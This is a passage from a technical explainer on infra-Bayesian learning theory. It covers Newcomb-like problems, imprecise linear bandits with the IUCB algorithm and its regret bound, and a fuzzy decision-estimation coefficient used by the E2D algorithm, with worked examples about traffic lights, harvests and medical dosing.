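10 · [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − p.

This changes with p at a rate of 20α − 11. If α is above 55 per cent, the best policy is to always take only the closed box, and if α is lower, it is to always take both. The program chose the best policy at every accuracy tested. It succeeds because it evaluates complete policies and lets its beliefs depend on the policy. However, the agent is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start and has nothing to learn, so the experiment tests neither the update rule nor worst-case planning.

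The general theory can also represent a perfect predictor with a set of environments, one for each prediction. On its own, the set wrongly favors taking both boxes, which guarantees $1, over taking only the closed box, which guarantees nothing. Appel and Kosoy's original solution, the "Nirvana trick", gives the agent an enormous reward if it ever contradicts the prediction. Nature minimizes the agent's reward, so it always chooses the environment with the correct prediction. Taking only the closed box is then worth $10, and taking both is worth $1.

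With a finite bonus, the trick can fail if a wrong prediction prevents the agent from ever contradicting it. Suppose a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if the driver predicts that the hitchhiker will pay afterwards. A hitchhiker left in the desert can never prove the driver wrong. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* instead uses "semi-environments", in which the probabilities of the next observation may add up to less than 1. Its theory uses losses, and missing probability adds no loss, so nature has no reason to choose an environment in which some is missing.

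In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an agent that follows evidential decision theory. They choose differently in counterfactual mugging, where someone tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If the coin had landed heads, they would have given the agent a much larger sum, but only if they predicted that the agent would pay on tails. After seeing tails, the evidential agent refuses because paying only loses money, but the infra-Bayesian agent pays because its update keeps track of the reward in the heads branch.

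### What the program cannot yet do

The program handles only finitely many outcomes and small collections of hypotheses, and its problems have no states, so an action never changes what the agent can do later. Aryal and colleagues say work on multi-step decisions is partly under way. Their agent's regret against the best policy for the true environment still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

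The tests also favoured the agent by giving it hypotheses that fit the environment. In the experiment with changing odds, the limits it assumed were exactly those the environment obeyed. In the trap experiment, its hypotheses included both the safe and the risky world, and in Newcomb's problem it knew everything about the predictor. Aryal and colleagues motivate their work by environments too complex for an agent to describe fully, but none of the experiments tests the agent in an environment where all its precise hypotheses are false and it has to learn which partial descriptions are true.

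## Bandits with linear structure: how the shape of the sets affects regret

When there are only a few actions, an agent can try each one many times and learn every class of infra-bandits without using its hypotheses. A city adjusting its traffic lights can't do this, because there are infinitely many possible timings. It needs hypotheses that connect the timings it has tried with the ones it hasn't. Kosoy studies imprecise linear bandits, a type of infra-bandit in which linear equations make this connection. One algorithm learns every class of these bandits, with regret that grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. The regret also depends on the geometry of the credal sets.

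### What the city can learn

In Kosoy's example of the roads to the beach and the cinema, the city chooses how long each light stays red and green where the third road crosses them. A driver who arrives at a random moment meets a red light with a probability equal to the share of time it is red, and then waits for half the red phase on average. If red lasts a seconds and green lasts b seconds, the average wait over all drivers is

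a² / (2(a + b)).

The reward is minus the total waiting time, assuming that queues never form. As before, a hypothesis fixes the expected numbers of leisure trips and of trips on the crossing road, and nature decides how the leisure trips divide between the beach and the cinema.

The best timing depends on the two unknown numbers. Suppose every phase must last at least 10 seconds, and the city expects 1,000 leisure trips and 4,000 trips on the crossing road. The city should again time both intersections alike, to guard against the worst split. If every phase lasts 10 seconds, drivers wait a total of 22,500 seconds. If the leisure routes have red for 20 seconds and green for 10, the total falls to 20,000 seconds, the lowest worst case possible. With 1,000 trips of each kind, 10-second phases would be better. The city therefore gains by learning how many trips of each kind to expect, but it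 doesn't need to predict the split.

Standard bandit methods don't fit this problem. Stochastic bandit methods assume that each timing always produces the same distribution of traffic. Adversarial bandit methods allow rewards to change arbitrarily over time, but they need either a limited number of actions or a reward that varies regularly with the action. Kosoy instead assumes that the set of distributions nature can choose from varies regularly with the action, though nature's choice from that set need not.

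### Four assumptions

An outcome is a list of numbers, such as the trips on each road. Kosoy first assumes that the expected outcome alone determines whether a distribution belongs to a credal set. Two distributions of traffic with the same averages are then either both in the set or both outside it. This assumption excludes nothing if there are finitely many outcomes, such as poor, fair and good harvests. One can write each outcome as a list with a 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else, so that the expected outcome is the full list of probabilities. If the agent sees only a numerical reward, one can add its square and higher powers to the list, which allows hypotheses about the variance.

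The next assumption is that the permitted expected outcomes are the solutions of linear equations. The farmer's hypothesis about rye qualifies because it requires the probabilities of poor and good harvests to be equal. The hypothesis about barley does not, because it requires the probability of a poor harvest to be at most 20 per cent, which is an inequality. Kosoy excludes inequalities only because doing so makes an upper bound on regret much easier to derive.

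The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome, with a slope of at most 1. For a convex function, varying the outcome around a given average can't lower the expected reward, so the worst-case value of an action is the lowest reward at any permitted expected outcome. The traffic example meets the condition after rescaling, because the total waiting time is linear in the number of trips. If a reward function isn't convex, one can replace it with the highest convex function that never exceeds it. This leaves every worst-case value unchanged, but the new function may be steeper, which increases the regret bound.

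Finally, the hypotheses must fit into a space with few dimensions. Each hypothesis is a vector θ, and for action x it permits the expected outcomes y that satisfy

F(x, θ, y) = 0.

The function F is linear in θ for fixed y, and linear in y for fixed θ. It can depend on the action in any continuous way. It may represent several equations, but their number must be the same for every action and hypothesis. The traffic example has two, one for each total.

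Ordinary linear bandits are the special case in which the expected reward of action x is exactly x·θ. Nature then has no choice of expected reward, although the reward can still vary at random.

### The algorithm

Kosoy calls the algorithm IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound". It keeps a confidence set, which contains the hypotheses that the data have not yet ruled out and at first includes the whole class. It then works in cycles:

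1. Find the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest maximin value, and take the action that attains this value.
2. Repeat that action and keep a running average of the outcomes. Put this average into the equations as y and solve for θ. The solutions are the parameter vectors that fit the average exactly.
3. Stop after τ rounds, as soon as some hypothesis in the confidence set is at least 2(D_Z + 1)η/√τ away from these solutions. Here D_Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space.
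4. Remove every hypothesis that is more than η/√τ away from the solutions, and start the next cycle.

η sets how much random error the agent allows for. Nature may change the distribution in every round, but under a true hypothesis each round's expected outcome satisfies the equations for the chosen action, and so does the average of these expected outcomes. The observed average differs from this expected average only by random error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√τ. If η is large enough, the agent almost certainly never rules out a true hypothesis. The agent has to repeat one action within a cycle because different actions can have different equations.

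The stopping rule ensures that, after each cut, the farthest surviving hypothesis is at most 1/(2(D_Z + 1)) times as far from the solutions as the farthest hypothesis was before the cut.

In the traffic example, the hypothesis with the highest maximin value is the one with the least traffic. If the city's initial hypotheses include any number of trips from zero upwards, IUCB first acts as if the roads were empty. The traffic counts soon contradict this, and IUCB cuts the hypotheses to those with totals close to the observed averages. It then acts on the lightest traffic among those and repeats the cycle. Later cycles take longer, because an allowance one tenth as wide requires 100 times as many days.

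### Why optimism and pessimism fit together

IUCB is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature does under it. A short calculation shows how the two combine. Let V(θ) be the maximin value of hypothesis θ. Suppose the true hypothesis θ* is still in the confidence set, and the algorithm has chosen θ′ and plays its action x for one cycle. Let ȳ be the average outcome, q the expected outcome permitted by θ′ that is closest to ȳ, and d the distance between them. Then

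V(θ*) ≤ V(θ′) ≤ r(x, q) ≤ r(x, ȳ) + d ≤ average reward + d.

The first step holds because the algorithm chose the hypothesis with the highest maximin value. The second holds because θ′ permits q, so q gives at least the worst-case reward under θ′. The last two steps use the reward function's bounded slope and convexity.

The agent's average reward is therefore at most d below what the true hypothesis guarantees. If d is small, the agent does nearly as well as that guarantee, even if θ′ is false. If d is large, the outcomes contradict θ′, and the agent can use them to narrow the confidence set.

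The argument fails if the agent is also optimistic about nature. Suppose the city assumed that leisure drivers would always choose the route with the shorter wait. Nature could send them down the other route every day, and the city would do worse than it expected every day. Because its hypothesis allows any split, the city would never have a reason to drop it. If the agent were instead pessimistic about the hypotheses, it would in effect merge them into one set and have no reason to experiment.

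### The regret bound

With a suitable η, the regret of IUCB over N rounds against any hypothesis in the class is

Õ(R S⁻¹ D_Z² D_W^(5/6) √N + D_Z² C).

The symbol Õ leaves out constant factors and powers of logarithms. The other quantities are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of rounds |
| D_Z | Dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses |
| D_W | Number of equations each hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome |
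| C | Difference between the highest and lowest possible reward |
| S | Sine of the smallest angle at which a credal set meets the boundary of the possible distributions |
| R | How unevenly the equations respond to changes in the outcome |

Because regret grows as √N, the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound, since IUCB only plays actions that are best under some hypothesis. Kosoy proves a similar bound that holds with any desired probability below 1, instead of on average.

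The factor D_Z² comes from the stopping rule and the number of cycles, which each contribute a factor of D_Z. The stopping rule allows an error proportional to D_Z, so a cycle of τ rounds can add regret proportional to D_Z √τ. Each cut reduces the volume of the confidence set's convex hull by at least a constant factor, until the set is so thin in one direction that its extent there no longer matters. The same argument then applies to the remaining directions, which gives about D_Z² cycles, times a logarithm. If K cycles share N rounds, the sum of their values of √τ is at most √(KN), which adds the second factor of D_Z. The term D_Z² C accounts for losing about one round's reward per cycle.

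In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, a forum post about the master's thesis behind this work, Kosoy presented the result as a complement to Tian and colleagues' result. Tian and colleagues studied games with states, which bandits lack, but the new regret bound depends on the dimension of the hypothesis class, as learning theorists generally expect. For ordinary linear bandits with D dimensions, however, the new bound is of order D²√N, while the best algorithms achieve D√N.

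### The angle S

The calculation above bounds the agent's loss in terms of d, the distance from the average outcome to the outcomes that θ′ permits. But IUCB only checks the equations, and some of their solutions have negative entries and so are not probability distributions. The average outcome can be close to one of these solutions but far from every distribution that θ′ permits.

The farmer's triangle of distributions over poor, fair and good harvests shows how this happens. One equation defines a straight line, and the credal set is the part of the line inside the triangle. If the line leaves the triangle at a steep angle, it quickly moves away from the edge, so a point in the triangle can be close to the line only if it is also fairly close to the credal set. If the line leaves at a shallow angle, it stays just outside the edge for some distance, close to many points of the triangle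 that are far from the credal set.

S is the lowest value of a ratio over all actions, all hypotheses and all points that solve the equations but lie outside the space of possible outcomes. The ratio is the point's distance from that space divided by its distance from the credal set. For a straight line that meets a straight edge, with ordinary distances, the ratio is the sine of the angle between them. For probability distributions, Kosoy measures distance by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each outcome.

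The bound depends on S because of one step. Suppose an average outcome is at distance e from the nearest solution p. Then p is at most e away from the space of possible outcomes, and so at most e/S from the credal set. The average is therefore at most e + e/S from the credal set, which is 2e when S is 1 and 101e when S is 0.01.

The table gives the sine for four possible hypotheses about barley. A poor harvest earns nothing in each case.

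| Requirement | Value of a fair harvest | Value of a good harvest | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor harvests have a probability of 20 per cent | Any | Any | 1 |
| Poor and good harvests are equally likely | Any | Any | 1 |
| Expected income is $3,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | 0.6 |
| Expected income is $50 | $100 | $10,000 | 0.01 |

Suppose the farmer tests the last hypothesis and every harvest is fair. The hypothesis allows fair harvests at most half the time, so this record is at distance 1 from the nearest distribution in the credal set. But judged by the equation alone, the hypothesis looks nearly right, because the record is only 0.01 away from a solution that gives poor harvests a probability of 0.5 per cent and good ones a probability of minus 0.5 per cent.

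Kosoy proves lower bounds on the sine. It is 1 for a hypothesis that fixes the probability of a single event, or of one event given another. If a hypothesis fixes the probabilities of k logically independent events, the sine is at least 1/k. Events are logically independent if every combination of them is possible, even if they are correlated. For example, twenty symptoms that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations, but a hypothesis that fixes the probability of each symptom has a sine of at least 1/20.

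If the possible outcomes form a ball of radius 1 instead of a triangle, and the solutions come within distance h of its centre, the sine is at least √(1 − h²). This bound falls to zero as the solutions approach a tangent, which touches the ball at one point and has a sine of zero because it stays very close to the surface near that point.

### The condition number R

R measures how much the equations' sensitivity to changes in the outcome varies across actions and hypotheses. The same numerical error is trivial if a small change in the outcome alters an equation's left side a great deal, but serious if it hardly alters it. When each action has one equation, R is the ratio of the highest sensitivity to the lowest over all actions and hypotheses. When there are several, R is the corresponding ratio for the least favourable combination of them.

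Part of this unevenness can come from how the equations are written. Doubling both sides of an equation doubles its sensitivity without changing its solutions. Kosoy therefore allows one scale factor for each hypothesis and one for each action, and recommends choosing them to minimize R. Some unevenness can remain, because there isn't a separate factor for each hypothesis-action pair.

The condition number of a linear map is the ratio between the most and the least it stretches any vector. When it is high, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. For each action, F defines a linear map from parameter vectors to equations. If there is one equation per action and each map is invertible, a suitable scaling makes R no larger than the highest of these maps' condition numbers. If a change in one parameter affects the equation 100 times as much as an equal change in another,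 the condition number is at least 100.

R is at most 2 if each hypothesis specifies the exact expected outcome of every action and this outcome is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant, as in ordinary linear bandits. A parameter with little effect is harmless in this case, because hypotheses that differ only in that parameter predict nearly the same outcomes and rewards.

### A patient with three symptoms

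Kosoy's second example is a doctor who treats a patient with three possible symptoms, A, B and C. Every month the doctor chooses a dose of each of several drugs, and then observes which symptoms occur. Under treatment x, symptom A has a probability of

f(x) + θ_A g(x),

where earlier studies have established the functions f and g, and θ_A is an unknown number between 0 and 1 that describes this patient. The probability of symptom C has the same form, but with separate functions and a separate unknown number for each of the four combinations of A and B. Nobody understands symptom B well. It may depend on the patient's whole history, so the hypothesis leaves its probability open.

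The doctor can learn the five unknown numbers but has to plan for the worst behaviour of B, which is unpleasant in itself and may also make C more likely. The reward depends on the severity of the symptoms and on the cost and long-term risks of the drugs.

Each unknown number needs two dimensions, one for the number and one for scale, so D_Z is 10. Each also has one equation, so D_W is 5. S is 1, because the hypothesis specifies the symptoms in sequence, and each step either fixes one conditional probability or leaves it free. Kosoy proves that for hypotheses built in sequence like this, the sine is at least the lowest sine of any step. R grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Three steps, each with an R of at most 2, give an R of at most 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

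These values are moderate, but the bound is still large. The factor in front of √N is 12 × 10² × 5^(5/6), or about 4,600. If rewards are between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed N, so the bound is informative only if 4,600√N is less than N. Even without the constants and logarithms that Õ leaves out, this requires more than about 21 million months. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee within one patient's lifetime.

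### When the hypotheses only set a lower limit

Linear equations are of little use to an agent that observes only its reward, because the expected reward is a single number, which an equation either fixes or leaves completely open. A hypothesis can instead guarantee each action at least a certain expected reward. Kosoy reports that simple examples of this kind often have poor regret bounds, and that this was an obstacle in early attempts at the theory. The paper doesn't give the argument, but a case is easy to construct.

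Suppose every action and every hypothesis is a unit vector in 100 dimensions. Under hypothesis θ, action x has an expected reward of at least x·θ, the cosine of the angle between them. An agent that knew θ could therefore guarantee an expected reward of 1 by playing x = θ. If the expected reward were exactly x·θ, the agent could find θ by measuring the average reward in 100 perpendicular directions. But because x·θ is only a lower limit, the expected reward can be ½ for every direction at least 60 degrees from θ. Trying one of these directions then tells the agent only that θ is at least 60 degrees away from it. Fewer than one direction in three million is within 60 degrees of θ, so after a million rounds the agent has most likely never tried one, and its expected reward in every round has been ½ less than it could have guaranteed by playing θ.

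The floors for the risky action in the earlier two-action example were also lower limits on the expected reward. They caused no difficulty because the agent had only one uncertain action to test. Lower limits become a problem when the agent has to search among many actions and the rewards of the wrong ones don't help it find the right one.

A small S can have the same effect even if the hypotheses are equations. We can add an alarm to the last example and have the hypothesis require the expected reward to be x·θ plus 100 million times the probability that the alarm sounds. Nature can still give an average reward of ½ for nearly every direction. An alarm probability of at most 1.5 in 100 million makes up the difference between x·θ and ½, so the alarm will probably not sound in the million rounds. This class satisfies all four assumptions and R is close to 1, but S is at most 2 in 100 million.

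Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves that the bound needs both R and S, using examples whose lower bounds on regret rule out any power-law bound without them. It is still unknown whether D_W is necessary.

Designers can sometimes avoid these problems by letting the agent observe more, or by stating what they know in a different form. For example, an agent can test equations about the probabilities of symptoms if it sees which symptoms occurred, but not if it sees only an overall health score. Kosoy's general result guarantees a sine of only 1/3 for a hypothesis that fixes the separate probabilities of three symptoms, but the sine stays at 1 for a hypothesis that fixes a sequence of conditional probabilities. These two hypotheses express different knowledge, however, so a designer can't always replace one with the other.

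### From Z² to Z

Appel and Kosoy improved the bound for problems with finitely many actions and observations and rewards between 0 and 1. They write Z for D_Z, W for D_W and T for the number of rounds, and quote the earlier result as

Õ(Z² (1/sine + 1) R √(WT)).

This has W^(1/2) where Kosoy's journal article has D_W^(5/6). The difference between 1/sine + 1 and S⁻¹ is immaterial, because S is never above 1 and the first expression is therefore at most twice the second. Their own bound is

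Õ(Z (1/sine + 1) R √(WT)).

Regret now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class, as it does for the best algorithms in ordinary linear bandits. The proof uses a general algorithm instead of IUCB, one that weighs an action's regret against the information it provides. The proof also replaces the infinite class with a finite list of slightly wider hypotheses.

For the patient, with a finite list of possible doses, the factor in front of the square root falls from about 5,400 in the version that Appel and Kosoy quote to about 540. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the time before the bound becomes informative falls from 29 million months to 290,000, or about 24,000 years.

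Both results concern how many rounds an agent needs, not how much computation. In every cycle, IUCB has to find the hypothesis with the highest maximin value in a confidence set that may have a complicated shape. Kosoy left open when a computer can do this efficiently, and Appel and Kosoy don't address computational efficiency.

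## The decision-estimation coefficient: which classes can be learned at a useful rate

IUCB works only if the hypotheses consist of linear equations. Appel and Kosoy improved its bound with an algorithm that works for any hypothesis class, given a good enough method for estimating what nature will do. The new algorithm's regret depends mainly on a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much an agent may lose in a round from which it learns little. If this coefficient shrinks too slowly as the agent gathers data, no algorithm can learn the class at a useful rate.

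### Earning or learning

In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) introduced the coefficient for ordinary hypotheses, which assign a single distribution to each action. They assume that one hypothesis in the class describes the environment exactly. In each round the agent has an estimate M̄ of the environment, based on its observations so far. When another hypothesis M is true, the agent can still do well if its action either earns nearly as much as the best action under M or produces observations that count against M̄.

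To measure how different two hypotheses look, Foster and colleagues use the Hellinger distance. With the scaling that Appel and Kosoy chose, the squared distance between two distributions over finitely many outcomes is

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ √(μ(o) · ν(o)).

D is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common. An agent needs roughly 1/D² observations to tell them apart. For example, D² is about 0.005 for two coins that land heads 50 and 60 per cent of the time, so the agent needs about 200 tosses.

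Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, gave the coefficient a form that is easy to interpret. Let p be the distribution from which the agent draws its action, and V(M) the highest expected reward that any action achieves under M. For an estimate M̄ and a small number ε, the coefficient is

min over p of max over M of ( V(M) − E_{a∼p}[f^M(a)] ),

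where M ranges over the hypotheses with E_{a∼p}[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε². The agent looks for a p that gives it low regret under every hypothesis that p can't easily distinguish from the estimate.

The choice of ε depends on T, the number of rounds the agent plays. If each round adds at most 1/T to the evidence, T rounds are not enough to tell two hypotheses apart reliably, so the agent must behave in much the same way under both. Therefore no algorithm can guarantee regret much below T times the coefficient at ε ≈ 1/√T. The best algorithms come close to this bound, but they need a somewhat larger ε because they also have to construct the estimate.

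Slot machines illustrate what the coefficient measures. With A machines, each play provides information about only one of them, and regret over T rounds grows as √(AT). If the agent also sees what every other machine would have paid, regret grows as √T, however many machines there are. In another example from the 2021 paper, the best machine's payout contains that machine's number in its distant decimal places. These digits hardly affect the average reward, but they let the agent find the best machine by trying each one about once, so its regret stops growing after about A rounds. The digits can't be detected by comparing average rewards, but they do affect the Hellinger distance.

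Researchers continue to adapt the coefficient. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) uses it to bound the losses an algorithm risks with a given probability. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) defines a variant for problems in which the agent sees context before each choice.

### Three changes for sets

When hypotheses are sets, an estimate can agree with several of them at once. Appel and Kosoy therefore replace the distance between distributions with an asymmetric distance between credal sets:

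D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

The distance from Ψ to Φ is zero if Ψ lies inside Φ, and small if Ψ nearly does. The farmer's hypothesis limits poor barley harvests to 20 per cent, and the neighbour's to 10 per cent. The distance from the neighbour's set to the farmer's is zero, because the neighbour's hypothesis refines the farmer's. The distance in the other direction is about 0.1. An estimate that barley fails 5 per cent of the time has distance zero to both sets, because it is consistent with both hypotheses. A symmetric distance would count the extra distributions in the farmer's set as an error.

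The regret term also changes. The classical version subtracts f^M(a), the average reward the agent would earn if M were true. When M is a set, f^M(a) is only the worst-case average, but regret depends on what the agent actually earns. The agent doesn't know that amount, so Appel and Kosoy subtract the estimate's value, f^M̄(a), and deal separately with the difference between this value and the actual reward.

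The last change softens the cutoff at ε². An estimator can keep its total error small over many rounds and still be far off in any one of them. In such a round, a hard cutoff removes the true hypothesis from those the agent protects itself against, so nothing limits the agent's regret. In 2023 Foster and colleagues called this "false exclusion" and designed a more complicated algorithm to avoid it. According to Appel and Kosoy, that algorithm did not generalise well to sets, so they used the softer cutoff instead.

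In their "fuzzy" coefficient, nature assigns each hypothesis a weight w(M). The weights are not negative and add up to at most 1. For an estimate M̄, the coefficient is

dec(ε, M̄) = min over p of max over w of Σ w(M) · ( V(M) − E_{a∼p}[f^M̄(a)] ),

where V(M) is now the maximin value of M, and the weights must satisfy

Σ w(M) · E_{a∼p}[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

A hypothesis at a squared distance of ε² or less can have a weight of 1. One at 2ε² can have at most ½, so up to half of the regret against it still counts. The weights may add up to less than 1, so w is a sub-probability distribution.

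The coefficient of the class, dec(ε), is the largest value over all estimates. An estimate may consist of sets, but single distributions are enough to reach the largest value. Replacing each set in an estimate with that set's worst member keeps the estimate's value the same and does not increase its distance to any hypothesis, so nature has at least as much freedom in choosing the weights.

### The coefficient for two hypotheses

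The safe action again always gives a reward of 0.4, but the risky action now gives either 0 or 1. Under hypothesis A, the risky action gives 1 with a probability of at least 0.7. Under hypothesis B, any probability is possible. The maximin values are 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B. Observations after the safe action carry no information.

Suppose the agent's estimate is that the risky action pays 20 per cent of the time, and the agent takes that action with probability p. Its expected reward according to the estimate is 0.4 − 0.2p. This falls short of B's value by 0.2p and of A's by 0.3 + 0.2p. The estimate has distance zero to B. Its squared distance to A is 0.136 for the risky action and zero for the safe one, so the weight on A is limited by

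w(A) · p · 0.136 ≤ ε².

Nature puts as much weight on A as this allows and the rest on B, so the weighted regret is 0.2p + 0.3 · w(A). The table shows the result for ε = 0.01.

| Probability of the risky action | Highest weight on A | Weighted regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.300 |
| 1% | 7.4% | 0.024 |
| 3.3% | 2.2% | 0.013 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.041 |
| 100% | 0.07% | 0.200 |

If the agent always takes the safe action, it never finds out that A is true. If it always takes the risky action, it learns quickly but, by its own estimate, gives up 0.2 per round. The best compromise is to take the risky action about once in 30 rounds.

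For other small values of ε, the best probability is about 3.3ε and the weighted regret is about 1.33ε. No estimate gives a noticeably higher value, so the coefficient of this class is about 1.33ε. For example, if the risky action gives a reward at least 70 per cent of the time under an estimate, the agent takes it and the value is zero.

With a hard cutoff, the agent could remove A from consideration by taking the risky action in just over 0.07 per cent of rounds. The coefficient for this estimate would then be 0.00015. But if A were true, the agent would lose about 0.3 in nearly every round, and the coefficient would not reflect that loss.

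### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm that uses the coefficient is called Estimations to Decisions, or E2D. It needs an estimator, a method that turns any history into an estimate. Appel and Kosoy build theirs from a simulated prediction market, but E2D works with others too. Each round has four steps:

1. The estimator produces an estimate from the history so far.
2. The agent finds the distribution p that attains the minimum in the fuzzy coefficient for this estimate, considering only hypotheses that it hasn't discarded.
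3. It draws an action from p and observes the result.
4. For each hypothesis, it adds up the expected squared distances from all its estimates so far, and discards the hypothesis if the total exceeds a limit β.

Two numbers describe the quality of the estimator over T rounds. The inaccuracy bound β limits the total squared distance from the estimates to any true hypothesis, averaged in each round over the actions the agent might draw. The optimism bound α limits the total amount by which the estimates' values exceed the actual expected rewards. Each bound must hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ, whatever nature does within a true hypothesis. The regret of E2D against any hypothesis in the class is then at most

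2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

The proof splits the agent's shortfall from V(M) in each round, where M is a true hypothesis, into two parts. The first is V(M) minus the estimate's value, and the second is the estimate's value minus the actual expected reward. Over all rounds, the second parts add up to at most α.

For the first part, let d be the expected squared distance from the round's estimate to M. If d is at most ε², M can have full weight in the coefficient, so the first part is at most dec(ε). If d is larger, M can still have a weight of ε²/d, so the first part is at most dec(ε) · d/ε². In both cases it is no more than

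dec(ε) · (1 + d/ε²).

The distances add up to at most β, which equals Tε², so the first parts add up to at most 2T · dec(ε). Each of the two bounds on the estimator fails with probability at most δ, and a failure adds at most T to the regret, which accounts for the term 2Tδ.

The soft cutoff helps here. A round with a bad estimate can have a large loss, but it also uses up part of the limited total β, so there can't be many such rounds. With a hard cutoff, the proof would give no bound on the loss in those rounds.

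E2D requires T in advance because ε depends on it. An agent that doesn't know T can run E2D for one round, then restart it for two, four, eight and so on, with comparable regret.

### Accurate but over-optimistic

For ordinary hypotheses, a low β implies a fairly low α. If the true hypothesis gives an action an expected reward of 0.8 and the estimate gives it 0.9, the two distributions differ, and this difference adds to β every time the agent takes the action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the over-optimism in a round is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance, so the total over T rounds is at most √(2Tβ).

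This reasoning fails for sets. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an action whose expected reward is at least 0.7 under a true hypothesis. The action reliably yields 0.8, but the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. Since 0.9 is also at least 0.7, the estimate lies inside the hypothesis's set, and the inaccuracy is zero in every round. The over-optimism, however, is 0.1 per round, so its total grows without limit.

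Such an error can mislead the agent permanently. Suppose the same hypothesis guarantees 0.85 from a second action, and the estimator predicts exactly 0.85 for it. The agent chooses the first action because its predicted reward is 0.9, but earns 0.8, which is 0.05 less per round than the hypothesis guarantees from the second action. Every reward and every estimate is consistent with the hypothesis, so checking the estimates against the hypothesis never reveals the mistake. The estimator also has to compare its predicted rewards with the actual ones.

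Averaging past rewards is not enough to keep α low. Suppose an action gives reward 1 in each of the first T/2 rounds and 0.7 in each round after that. If the agent always takes this action, the average matches the reward in the first half. In the second half, the average falls slowly from 1 to 0.85 while the reward is 0.7, so the total over-optimism is about 0.1T. The agent has no regret against a hypothesis that guarantees 0.7, since it received more than that in the first half. But the bound for E2D does not account for early gains, and α alone makes the bound grow in proportion to T.

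### Which classes pass the test

An agent can learn a class in the weaker sense, with average regret tending to zero, but learn it too slowly to be useful. If average regret after T rounds is 1/ln T, it is 7 per cent of the highest possible reward after a million rounds and 3.6 per cent after a trillion. Appel and Kosoy use the stricter definition, under which total regret grows no faster than T^q for some fixed q below 1. For q = ½, average regret after a million rounds is of the order of 0.1 per cent.

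Kosoy and Pathak give another reason to insist on a fixed power, based on computing time. Suppose a learner needs 2^n steps of computation for a problem of size n. It can act arbitrarily for the first 2^n rounds and only then do the computation, which by then is short compared with its history. Its average regret still tends to zero, so it formally counts as fast even though it is impractical. To exclude such learners, Kosoy and Pathak require regret to be at most a polynomial in n times T raised to a fixed power less than 1. A learner that wastes 2^n rounds violates this limit when n is large.

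The fuzzy coefficient nearly settles which classes satisfy the stricter definition. Suppose it shrinks at least as fast as ε^s for some positive s, and the class has an estimator for which α and β both grow more slowly than some fixed power of T below 1. If β grows as T^b, then ε shrinks as T^(−(1−b)/2), and the first term of the E2D bound grows as

T^(1 − s(1−b)/2).

The exponent is below 1. The agent can make δ shrink as a power of T, so the remaining terms also stay below a fixed power of T, and E2D learns the class.

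Conversely, if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, then the worst-case regret of any algorithm grows faster than T^q for every q below 1. This holds even if the algorithm knows T in advance, and it requires no assumption about estimators.

A lock with infinitely many possible codes is an extreme case. Each action enters one code, and each hypothesis guarantees a reward of 1 for a particular code and nothing for the others. Suppose the estimate is that no code ever gives a reward. Whatever distribution the agent draws its codes from, some codes have probability below ε². Nature can put all the weight on the hypothesis for one of these, so the coefficient is 1 for every ε. With only N codes, the agent can try them all equally often, and the value for this estimate is Nε² as long as that is below 1. This matches the roughly N attempts the agent needs.

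Traps don't appear in this classification. A hypothesis here sets the same limits on nature in every round, so an action can't reduce what the hypothesis guarantees later. Problems with states fit the framework only if the agent starts afresh in each episode, with each episode counting as one round.

The two halves of the result leave some classes undecided, because a class may have a coefficient that shrinks quickly but no good enough estimator. For ordinary hypotheses, Foster and colleagues showed in 2021 that this need not matter, because an agent can ignore details of the environment that don't affect which action is best. In many cases, their bound replaces the complexity of the hypotheses with that of the set of potentially best actions. With A slot machines, the estimation term in the bound then grows as the logarithm of A instead of in proportion to A.

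### How far apart the bounds are

Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their bounds are not tight. The table compares them for three rates at which the coefficient might shrink, leaving out logarithms and the estimation term. The last column shows the 2023 lower bound for ordinary hypotheses whose own coefficient shrinks at the same rate.

| Coefficient | Upper bound for sets | Lower bound for sets | Lower bound for ordinary hypotheses |
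|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | None | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | T^(3/4) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | T^(5/6) |

The slower rates occur in natural problems. Suppose an agent chooses from a continuous range of actions and knows only that similar actions have similar average rewards. With ordinary hypotheses, the coefficient shrinks as ε^(1/2) if two numbers describe each action and as ε^(1/3) if four do.

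The lower bound for sets is weaker because its proof subtracts a multiple of √(T ln T) · ε from the coefficient. The proof compares an environment that follows the estimate with others that obey the hypotheses but resemble the estimate as closely as possible. The subtraction is needed because an agent can notice the difference over T rounds and change its behaviour, which may reduce its regret. The bound is useful only if ε is small enough for the coefficient to exceed this term. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, making ε smaller doesn't help, because both shrink at the same rate.

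In general, if the coefficient shrinks as ε^s, the upper bound has exponent 1 − s/2 and the lower bound has exponent 1 − s/(2 − 2s). Both exponents approach 1 as s approaches zero, so the bounds agree about which classes are too hard. When s is at least ⅔, the lower bound's exponent is zero or negative, so that bound is useless for the classes that are easiest to learn.

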